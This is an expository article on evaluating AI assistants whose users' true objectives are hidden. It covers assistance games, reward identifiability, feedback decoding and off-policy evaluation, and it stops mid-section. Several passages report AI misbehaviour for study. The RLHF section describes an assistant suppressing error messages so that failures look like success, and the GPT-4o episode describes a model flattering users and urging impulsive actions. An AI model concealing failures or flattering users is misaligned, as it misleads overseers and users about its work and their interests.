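# Evaluating AI Assistants When the True Objective Cannot Be Scored

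## The hidden objective and the missing comparison

An AI assistant is a program that acts for a person or advises them, to help them get what they want. Some assistants are narrow, such as a desktop tool that guesses which folder someone is about to open. Others are chatbots that people ask about jobs, illness and money. Evaluating an assistant means finding out whether its users are better off for using it. The developer can record what a user typed and what the assistant replied, but not what the user really valued or how the same user would have fared without the assistant.

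An *assistance policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule, possibly random, that an assistant uses to choose its next reply or action based on what it has seen so far. Two versions of the same chatbot are two policies. The *hidden objective*, written $\theta$, is what the user really values. It determines how good an outcome is but is never recorded.

### Assistance games

Researchers model this situation as an *assistance game*. A person and an assistant act in a shared environment and have the same reward, which depends on $\theta$, and only the person knows $\theta$. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gave an early version, in which a person picks a goal from a finite list at the start of each episode, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find. The assistant observes the state of the world and every action the person takes, but not the goal. Since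 any earlier action may be evidence about the goal, the assistant's policy must depend on the whole history, not only the present state. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) then made the person a second player, who may give up some immediate reward to teach the assistant about $\theta$.

Each game between a person and an assistant begins with a random draw of a starting state and a $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know. Only the person sees $\theta$. At each step $t$, both players see the state $s_t$, the person picks an action $a^H_t$, and the assistant picks an action $a^R_t$. Both receive the same reward $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$, and the game moves to a new state. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person moves first and the assistant observes the move before acting, which is closer to a conversation.

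The *policy value* of an assistant is the average worth, by the hidden objective, of what happens when people use it:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The sum adds the rewards over $T$ steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over people's objectives, starting situations and chance. The average also depends on how people behave, so the same assistant may be worth much more to users who explain what they want than to users who do not.

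*Regret* is the shortfall from a perfectly informed helper. If $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy for an assistant that does get to see $\theta$, then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = V(\pi^{*}) - V(\pi)$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate regret with a small example. A person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose people make one of each whenever their $\theta$ lies between one third and two thirds. If the robot starts with every $\theta$ equally likely and sees the person make one of each, its best choice is to act on the average, one half, and make 50 of each. The result is worth 50. If the person's $\theta$ is 0.5, no choice would have been better, and the regret is zero. If it is 0.6, 90 paperclips would have been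 worth 54, so the regret is 4. The record is identical in both cases, so nobody can work out the regret from it without learning $\theta$ some other way.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines regret differently. It lets $\theta$ change from round to round and measures the shortfall from the best pair of policies in hindsight, one for the person and one for the assistant. A person who signals badly therefore adds to the regret. The assistant in this setting sees the reward after each round, information that the developer of a real assistant lacks.

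Regret also differs from benefit. An assistant may fall far short of a perfect helper and still leave its users much better off than they would be without it. Fern and colleagues proved that in a restricted version of their model, a simple policy has regret no greater than the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal is beforehand. The restrictions include an assumption that assistance never hurts. Testing that assumption is a large part of evaluating an assistant that gives advice.

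### Experiments that assign the goal

Value and regret can be measured when someone other than the user sets $\theta$. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale in a version of Minecraft, the block-building video game. The goal is a house from a collection that people built in an earlier project, and only the person being helped can see the plan. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty. Placing or removing a block correctly earns +1 and doing so incorrectly earns −1, whichever player does it.

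The assistant, also named AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network predicts from the history which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. During training, a search procedure uses those predictions to evaluate possible sequences of actions and picks a promising one.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested assistants on a simulated person, a program that combines planning with imitation of five real people they had recorded building houses. One rival assistant, like autocomplete in a code editor, predicted the person's next action and took it when confidence in the prediction was high. Another was the same predictor, trained further on recordings of a human expert helping someone build.

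| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocompletion | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

A score this fine-grained makes a useless assistant easy to spot. In a separate test, an assistant trained with PPO, a standard method, built 0% of the house and saved the simulated person no work.

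Sixteen real people then took part. Each had a different house and built it five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. Participants could see a transparent blueprint of the house, but the helpers could not. They rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on average on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Laidlaw and colleagues describe one episode in which the assistant had built the walls one block too high. After the person broke one block of the extra row, the assistant helped clear the rest.

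Every block could be scored against the blueprint. Each participant also built the same house alone, which gave an unassisted build to compare with the assisted ones. The order of the builds varied because people get faster with practice. Finishing the house was the assigned task, so nobody had to argue about whether it was the right goal.

Recent tests of language models assign goals too. In *π-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 plays a user with hidden intents. After each reply, the simulated user checks whether the assistant has already met any of these intents, then whether it has asked a well-aimed question. Separate graders mark the finished work against a checklist. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes a test in which a robot has only some of a person's goals and a language model has to name the missing ones. The strongest model, Qwen, found 75% of the withheld goals in one planning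 domain. An answer counted as correct only if it named every missing goal and no others, so a model could find most of the goals and still fail most of the questions. All these experiments measure how well an assistant can find and serve an objective that somebody has written down.

### A career adviser in use

Nobody writes down $\theta$ for the users of a deployed assistant, and many of those users have nothing like a blueprint. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude conversations and found that in roughly 6% of them, users asked for guidance on what to do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 26% concerned work and careers.

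Suppose a company runs an assistant for career advice and is considering replacing version A with version B. In a trial, B received more thumbs-up than A, and its sessions ran longer. Is B better for users?

One of those users is a forty-year-old accountant who has a place on a teacher-training course and would earn much less as a teacher. She leans towards resigning this month. The table gives invented scores, out of ten, for how things turn out for her with no assistant, with A and with B, by three standards someone might apply.

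| Standard | No assistant | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she wants on the day she asks | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| What she would want after full information and reflection | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| How well her life goes over the following years | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The company has none of these nine numbers. The first gap is that it has no score for what happened. Its record ends with the conversation and holds the text, the length of the session and perhaps a thumbs-up. If the accountant used A, and some years later an infallible instrument gave a reading of 7 for how things went by her considered wishes, that would fill one cell. It would not show whether A had raised the figure from 5, as in the table, or lowered it from 9. It also would not settle whether to measure her considered wishes or something else, such as how well her life went, for which an equally infallible reading would have been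 6.

The second gap is the missing comparison. Statisticians describe it with *potential outcomes*, which are what would happen to a person under a given assistant, or under none. If $Y_A(u)$ is the outcome for user $u$ with version A and $Y_B(u)$ is the outcome with version B, the effect of B relative to A on that user is $Y_B(u) - Y_A(u)$. Since the accountant makes her decision once, with one version, we can never observe both outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The problem is easy to overlook when the starting conditions can be restored. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off feels sure of both outcomes, but Holland pointed out that this assumes the light wasn't flickering anyway. Rebuilding the same Minecraft house is similar to flicking a switch, but someone who resigns from a job can't go back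 to the same starting conditions and try the alternative.

The usual workaround is to estimate an average difference, $\mathbb{E}[Y_B] - \mathbb{E}[Y_A]$, from different people who used different versions, instead of the effect on each individual. How those people came to use their version matters a great deal. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) also warns that one person's outcome can depend on what other people received.

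A company can have such a comparison and still lack the score. In April 2025 OpenAI tried out an update of the ChatGPT model GPT-4o in an A/B test, which compares groups of users on different versions. Users who had the update seemed to like it, and most other evaluations looked good, though some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show this. The test compared two columns, but its row was thumbs-up and usage, which is not one of the three rows in the accountant's table. Adding more users to the test could not have settled which of those three rows to use.

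That choice of row is the third gap, and the word "really" in "what the user really values" hides it. An assistant that serves the accountant's present wishes treats her as the judge of her own life, but she may be tired, or wrong about the salary. Serving her considered wishes corrects for that, but the assistant must guess what she would think in circumstances that may never arise. Her well-being can be something she would never endorse, and an assistant that steered her towards it against her wishes would be hard to call hers. Each standard gives a different $\theta$ and so a different $V$, and in the table B ranks first under two of them and last under the other. Anthropic counts honesty, respect for the user's autonomy and the absence of flattery among the marks of good guidance, and treats the question of what good guidance is as open.

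Agreeing on a standard would not give the company the data it needs to apply it. If everyone settled on considered wishes, the company would know that it wanted the middle row, but it would still have no record of what any user would want after reflection. It also could not observe how the accountant's life would have gone with the version she did not use.

Once a standard is fixed, the company's *estimand*, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, is $V(\pi_B) - V(\pi_A)$. The two figures from the trial could occur whether this difference is positive or negative. B may ask about savings, family and fallback plans before it answers, so that people stay longer and leave with a plan they are glad of. Or it may agree with whatever they were leaning towards, which is pleasant and keeps them talking. It may well do the first for some users and the second for others, in which case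 the sign depends on how many users are in each group and how much they gain or lose. B could also beat A even if the users of both would have done better to call a friend, so the estimand doesn't show whether either version is better than no assistant.

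## What behaviour and feedback can reveal about a hidden objective

A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine it. Collecting more data reduces sampling error but doesn't make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable. If a broken sensor reads "warm" at every temperature, an engineer learns no more about the temperature from a million readings than from one. The hidden objective $\theta$ determines a reward $R$ for every outcome. With unlimited records of what people do and how they react, could an evaluator work out $R$, or at least enough of it to know which of two assistants has the higher policy value?

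### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring the reward behind observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with an easy case, in which the person behaves optimally and the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state. Even then, many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. These always include a constant reward, since all behaviour is optimal when every outcome is valued equally.

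Suppose the accountant who is thinking of becoming a teacher can stay in her job, resign now, or keep the job and train part-time. She is fully informed, never errs, and chooses to train part-time. It follows that

$$R(\text{part-time}) \ge R(\text{stay}) \quad\text{and}\quad R(\text{part-time}) \ge R(\text{resign})$$

Her choice leaves open whether resigning would have been nearly as good or a disaster, and whether it would have been better than staying.

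For decisions that unfold over time, call the action she takes in each state $a_1$. Her behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the long-run value of each state if she carries on as usual. The inequality therefore requires her usual action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to. If some $R$ satisfies it, so does any positive multiple of $R$. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but the rejected rewards fit the data just as well.

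Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the order of preference unchanged, and that an observer can remove much of the remaining doubt by watching an optimal person in enough different environments. For example, someone could offer the accountant only two options, staying or resigning. But the multiplier matters when policy value is an average over many users. If version B of an assistant helps one user and harms another, whether the average is positive or negative depends on how the evaluator scales the two users' rewards relative to each other, and the users' separate choices do not determine that scale.

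### Planners and rewards

People forget things, misjudge risks and act out of habit, so an observer has to infer how they decide as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann model how someone decides as a *planner*, a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and produces behaviour. The planner includes the person's good sense and biases. Even a perfect record of behaviour shows only the combination $p(R)$. Any reward can fit that record, because some planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.

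For comparing assistants, the most troublesome case is a complete reversal. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A rational person with reward $R$ behaves identically to a perfectly irrational person with reward $-R$, who always chooses the option they value least.

Suppose $R$ gives +1 for a user who changes career and −1 for one who does not. 40% of users change career with version A of the career adviser, and 70% do with version B. Under $R$, the value of A is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the value of B is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Under $-R$, both signs flip.

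| Explanation of the records | Value of A | Value of B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational users with reward $R$ | −0.2 | 0.4 | B |
| Perfectly irrational users with reward $-R$ | 0.2 | −0.4 | A |

Thumbs-up ratings do not help, since pressing a button is behaviour too. If the users are perfectly irrational, they press it when a reply has served them badly. More records do not help either. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two explanations after seeing data $D$ are

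$$\frac{P(p, R \mid D)}{P(-p, -R \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid p, R)}{P(D \mid -p, -R)} \times \frac{P(p, R)}{P(-p, -R)}$$

The first ratio on the right equals 1 for every possible $D$, so the odds don't change. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that builds on the planner argument, calls such preferences "prediction-identical". The difference between them matters for helping users, though not for predicting what they will do.

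Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an existing theorem to an assistant that makes no assumptions about the reward. Whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward, so cautious behaviour can at best halve the worst-case regret.

### Simplicity and assumptions about people

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, but this preference does not reliably rule out the theory that a person systematically defeats their own wishes, even though that theory sounds more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A program for $p$ and $R$ needs only a few more instructions to produce $-p$ and $-R$, so the two pairs have nearly the same complexity.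 The reversed pair might come out a few bits longer, but changing the programming language could erase or reverse so small a gap.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that simplicity favours absurd explanations over sensible ones. Any pair of reward and planner that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards and copies what the person does. Another combines a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person does with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward.

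To conclude that simplicity would pick one of these, they also need the sensible pair to be clearly more complex, which they argue but do not prove. They point out that a sensible pair must specify the strength of every bias, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But any program that reproduces the behaviour must also reproduce those effects. The shortest such program may work through something like real wants and reasoning, much as a short description of the planets' paths uses gravity instead of listing positions. Their broader case against simplicity is therefore incomplete, but the near-tie between $R$ and $-R$ does not depend on it.

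To infer preferences from behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann add what they call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They observe that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Observation alone cannot supply these judgements, so people must already share some such assumptions.

An assumption strong enough to rule out $-R$ can be quite modest. In a standard model of noisy choice, someone picks option $a$ over option $b$ with probability

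$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(R(a) - R(b))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $R$ leaves the probability unchanged. We can rule out the reversed reward by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, which means that people pick the better of two options more than half the time.

The rest of the model requires stronger assumptions. It treats errors as random and as rarer when more is at stake, so a mistake that someone makes repeatedly looks like a preference. People do make systematic errors, but an evaluator who wants only the sign of $R$ can assume less. It may be enough to assume that users are more likely to approve of help that succeeds than of help that fails. Researchers can check this when they assign the goal, as in the Minecraft experiment, but they would still have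 to assume that it holds for career decisions.

### Judging from a partial view

The noisy-choice model also assumes that the person giving feedback knows what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) drops that assumption in studying *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this common training method, people compare pairs of outputs, and the developer trains the assistant to produce what they prefer.

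Let $s$ be the sequence of events that really occurred, $G(s)$ its total reward, and $o(s)$ what the evaluator sees of it. After seeing $o$, the evaluator gives each possible sequence $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid o)$. The evaluator's comparisons then follow the expected reward under those beliefs:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. A failed attempt is worth 5 less than stopping after the drivers. The assistant can also suppress error messages during the installation, and a failure then leaves the same log as not trying. Hiding the failure lowers the value to the user by a further $r$, because nobody can deal with it right away.

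Let $q$ be the evaluator's suspicion, on seeing such a log, that it conceals a failure. Relative to stopping, a visible failure scores −5 and a hidden one scores $-q(5+r)$. Training therefore favours suppressing the messages whenever

$$q < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If $r$ is 5, this holds until evaluators think concealment is more likely than not. If $r$ is zero, it holds unless they are certain of concealment.

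Greater suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA is so likely to fail that the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. A suspicious evaluator marks down the log of an assistant that honestly stops there, so training favours a visible attempt that was not worth making. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value and evaluators underrate it less. In *deceptive inflation*, evaluators overrate the assistant more, and it looks at least as good as before. They proved that if one policy is worse than another but looks at least as good to the evaluator, it must show overjustification, deceptive inflation or both, relative to the better policy. The accountant is in a similar position to these evaluators when she rates an answer about pension rules she has never read.

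An analyst who knew what evaluators believed could undo part of the distortion in their feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with a simulated robot hand that stopped in front of a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. An analyst who knew about this mistake could infer that they meant to approve grasping the ball, not stopping in front of it.

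Even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may leave some ambiguity. In the noisy-choice model, Lang and colleagues proved, unlimited comparisons determine $G$ up to a constant and up to any element of

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ turns the rewards of single states into totals for whole sequences, and $\mathbf{B}$ averages those totals over the evaluator's beliefs. The intersection contains every change to the totals that a change in state rewards could produce and that the averaging cancels out.

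In one of their examples, where the assistant chooses how much detail to log, the intersection contains only zero, so the analyst can recover $G$ up to a constant. In the CUDA example it also contains nonzero elements, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose an evaluator who sees this log thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that the assistant suppressed them. If the reward for success with suppression rises by 3 and the reward for success without it falls by 1, the evaluator's average reward for this log changes by ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0. No comparison can detect the change, although a large enough change of this kind would make suppression look like the better policy.

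Where no ambiguity remains, small errors in the model of beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals. Getting such a model is harder. Lang and Forré doubt that people form probabilities over whole sequences of events, and instead describe beliefs as the strengths of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, across all the cases shown, cover the combinations of features that can occur. The analyst can use a broader model than the true one, as long as it can represent every reward and pattern of feedback that the true one allows and itself leaves no ambiguity. Lang and Forré propose using large AI models to construct it, but their results so far are theorems and worked examples.

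### Feedback with no agreed meaning

Many reactions to an assistant, such as a pause or a follow-up question, have no agreed meaning, unlike a comparison, which is understood to mean that the evaluator thought one output was better. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) showed that under certain assumptions a program can learn to interpret such reactions and act on them without seeing a reward.

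In each round, the program sees a context $x$ and takes an action $a$. The result is a hidden reward $r$, either 1 or 0, and some feedback $y$, which the program does see. Xie and colleagues assume that once the reward is given, the feedback does not depend on the context or the action:

$$y \perp (x, a) \mid r$$

Suppose users say thanks after 80% of good replies and 30% of bad ones, regardless of which version of the assistant wrote the reply or what it was about. Version A gives good replies 60% of the time and version B 70%. A receives thanks 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of the time, and B 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%. The difference in thanks is half the difference in quality because users are 50 percentage points more likely to say thanks after a good reply than a bad one.

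In general, let a *decoder* $\psi$ turn each piece of feedback into a guess between 0 and 1 at the reward, and let $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ be a policy that is known to do badly. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\psi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{bad}}}[\psi(y)] = \big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta_\psi$$

where $\Delta_\psi$ is the decoder's average guess after good outcomes minus its average guess after bad ones. If $\Delta_\psi$ is positive, the decoder ranks policies correctly, even if it is often wrong about single replies.

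The decoder might also be backwards, in which case the worst policy scores best. Xie and colleagues rule this out by measuring improvement over the bad policy. If that policy guesses at random among ten answers, one of which is right, it succeeds 10% of the time. A backwards decoder can then show an improvement of at most 0.1, because the success rate can only fall from 10% to zero, while a correct decoder can show up to 0.9. The program searches for the policy and decoder with the largest improvement, so it avoids a backwards decoder if the data are plentiful and the feedback is clear enough. With only two answers, random guessing is right half the time and the method fails. To use the method on a career adviser, a company would need a version that it already knew gave mostly bad advice.

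Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The program guessed the digit in each image and received an image of a 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong, without being told what these meant. It learned to recognise 82.2% of digits from 60,000 random guesses. A program trained on the true reward reached 85.6%, and one trained on the correct labels reached 90.6%.

Sorting the feedback into ones and zeros would also have worked here, but it can fail in general. Xie and colleagues describe ten tasks, one for each digit. In the task for 7, a right guess is followed by an image of a 7 and a wrong guess by an image of some other digit. Under random guessing, all ten digits appear equally often in every task, so the feedback alone is not enough to identify which digit stands for success. The program has to connect each image with the context and the guess that led to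 it.

### When reactions depend on the reply or the user

The independence assumption fails if people react to the action itself as well as to how good it was. Suppose B flatters its users, so that they say thanks after 50% of its bad replies instead of 30%. If only half its replies are good, users thank it 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% of the time. This is the same rate as before, when 70% of its replies were good, but now A is the better version.

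*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the 2021 method fails badly. There are ten equally common contexts and ten actions, and the right action is the one with the same number as the context. The feedback for a wrong action is that action's number, and the feedback for a right action is the next number up, with 1 following 10. Both a perfect policy and random guessing produce every number equally often, so no decoder scores the perfect policy higher. A policy that always takes action 1 is right only a tenth of the time, the same as random guessing, but it receives the number 1 nine times in ten. A decoder that treats 1 as praise therefore scores this policy 0.9 and random guessing 0.1.

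Their own method allows the feedback to depend on the action, but assumes that it does not depend on the context once the action and the reward are given. For each action, the method looks at all the cases with that action and searches for a prediction based on the context and a reading of the feedback that rise and fall together. Under this assumption, only the reward can link them. To determine whether a high reading means a high or a low reward, the method needs a policy for each action under which that action is known to be right either clearly less or clearly more than half the time.

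The table compares the two methods on tasks where the feedback contains the action. In the brain-scan task, a program guesses which of three numbers a person is imagining. The simulated scan mixes the sight of the guess with the person's judgement of it.

| Task | Program that sees the reward | 2021 method | 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 classification datasets | 58.0% | 15.7% | 35.7% |
| The 83 largest of these datasets | 58.4% | 11.9% | 50.1% |
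| Simulated brain scans, 1% noise | – | 32.6% | 89.1% |
| Simulated brain scans, 10% noise | – | 33.3% | 64.3% |

On the classification datasets, the 2021 method did worse than always giving the same answer, which was right 25.3% of the time on average. On the brain scans, it did no better than chance.

People also differ in how they express satisfaction. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) allows feedback to depend on the context, which can include who the user is, but assumes that the action affects feedback only through the reward. The program first acts at random and learns to guess from the feedback which action it took. If one of ten replies is good, praise points to that reply, while disapproval leaves nine equally likely. Feedback that narrows down the action is therefore a sign of success if good actions are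 rare. The resulting reward estimate is exact for the best action and never too high for the others. It is suitable for finding the best policy, but it could rank two ordinary versions of an assistant in the wrong order by underestimating one more than the other.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to interactions of several steps with feedback only at the end. In some final states, every action is equally good or bad, so the feedback can't be used to infer how good the state is. The designer has to supply the value of these states, for instance zero for a conversation that ends in a generic "I don't know".

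*An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) keeps the original independence assumption but deals with noisier feedback. Its method searches for a decoder such that, given the decoded reward, the feedback depends as little as possible on the context and the action. Finding such a decoder would not show that the feedback is independent of the context and the action given the reward users care about.

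Feedback on a chatbot probably depends on both its style and the individual user. None of these methods lets the feedback depend freely on the context and the action together. Some restriction is unavoidable because, as Xie, Saran and colleagues point out, feedback that merely repeats the context and the action adds no information about the reward.

### Ranking by agreement

When several rewards fit the data, an evaluator can still rank two versions of an assistant if every such reward gives the same order. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rewards that fit the data under the stated assumptions. Version B ranks above version A if $V_R(\pi_B) \ge V_R(\pi_A)$ for every $R$ in $\mathcal{R}$, with a strict inequality for at least one. If the order depends on the reward, the evaluator can report the lowest and highest values of $V_R(\pi_B) - V_R(\pi_A)$ over the set.

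The accountant's informed choice showed that training part-time was at least as good for her as staying or resigning. Suppose that, among users with the same ranking, version A leads 50% to train part-time, 30% to stay and 20% to resign, while version B leads 60% to train part-time, 20% to stay and 20% to resign. B ranks above A because it moves 10% of users from staying to something at least as good. A third version that leads 50% to train part-time, 10% to stay and 40% to resign cannot be ranked against A, because it moves 20% of users from staying to resigning and her choice did not show which of those she preferred.

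If the evaluator assumes nothing about how people decide, the set contains $-R$ whenever it contains $R$. The range of possible differences is then symmetric around zero, so the evaluator cannot rank any version above another.

The same approach works when the standard is in dispute. In the invented scores for the accountant, A did better than having no assistant by two of the three standards and equally well by the third, so we can rank it higher without knowing which standard is right. We can't rank B against A or against having no assistant, because the standards give conflicting results for both comparisons.

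When the evidence is feedback, the bounds also have to cover uncertainty about how people react. Suppose the company knows that users say thanks after 80% of good replies from either version and 30% of bad replies from A. For bad replies from B, it knows only that the rate $b$ lies between 30% and 50%. Since B received thanks 65% of the time, its share of good replies must be

$$v_B = \frac{0.65 - b}{0.8 - b}$$

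B's share is 70% if $b$ is 30% and 50% if $b$ is 50%. A's share is 60%, so B could be better or worse by 10 percentage points. The two versions are equal when $b$ is 42.5%. To rank them, the company would have to find out whether B's users say thanks for more or less than 42.5% of its bad replies.

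## Estimating a new assistant's value from an old assistant's records

Suppose a company has chosen a score, such as users' ratings, and wants to know how a new version of its assistant would score before releasing it. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating this from records that another version produced. The version that produced the records is the *logging policy*, $\pi_0$, and the version being evaluated is the *candidate policy*, $\pi$. Websites have the same problem with ads. A site can use old logs to estimate how a new rule for choosing ads would affect revenue, but the logs show only how visitors responded to the ads they saw (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*).

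Each record contains a context $x$, which is what the assistant had seen so far, the action $a$ it took, and the score $y$ that followed. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the average score of action $a$ in context $x$, the candidate's average score is

$$V_y(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\right]$$

This equals the policy value only if $y$ measures the hidden objective.

### Reweighting the records

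Suppose the old career adviser answers directly 80% of the time and asks a clarifying question 20% of the time. The candidate answers directly 30% of the time and asks 70% of the time. In 1,000 logged replies, users rated 480 of 800 direct answers and 140 of 200 questions as good, so the old assistant's average is 0.62. Compared with what the candidate would do, this log has too many direct answers and too few questions. *Importance weighting* corrects the proportions by giving each record the weight

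$$w = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$$

A direct answer gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and a question gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The estimate for the candidate is the weighted sum of scores divided by the number of records:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i = \frac{480 \times 0.375 + 140 \times 3.5}{1000} = 0.67$$

This estimator is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many possible logs equals the true value. In any context $x$, the old assistant takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, and this probability cancels the denominator of the weight:

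$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,y \mid x] = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,w\,\mu(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mu(x,a)$$

The company must know the old assistant's probabilities, which is easy if the system saved them with each choice. Those choices must also have depended only on the recorded context and chance. For example, if users with easier problems had picked one version, the weights would not correct for that difference in difficulty.

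The proof also requires *overlap*, which means the old assistant must have had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. Suppose the old assistant had never asked questions. All 1,000 records would then be direct answers with a weight of 0.3, and if users rated 60% of them as good, the estimate would be 0.18. That figure leaves out the 70% of cases in which the candidate would ask a question, because the log contains no evidence about them. For the same reason, an assistant's log cannot show how its users would have fared without one.

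Even with overlap, chance affects the estimate. Suppose the log had happened to contain 220 questions and 780 direct answers, with the same rates of good ratings. The weights would add up to 1,062.5 instead of 1,000, and the estimate would rise to 0.71 just because the old assistant happened to ask more often. The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

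$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This gives 0.67 again. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) proposed this estimator for learning from such logs. It is slightly biased, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages, but the bias shrinks towards zero as the log grows.

Another correction subtracts a baseline $\beta$ from every score before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

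$$\beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(y_i - \beta)$$

The weights average 1, so this estimator is unbiased for any $\beta$ chosen in advance. Jeunen and Gupta (2026) proved in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that, with the best baseline, it is at least as accurate as the self-normalised estimator in large samples. The advantage can be large when the two policies differ a lot, but here it is tiny. Both methods have a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.023, compared with 0.037 for plain importance weighting.

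### Predicting the missing scores

The *direct method* uses the log to fit a model $\hat\mu(x,a)$ that predicts the score of any action in any context. It then averages the predictions over the actions the candidate would take:

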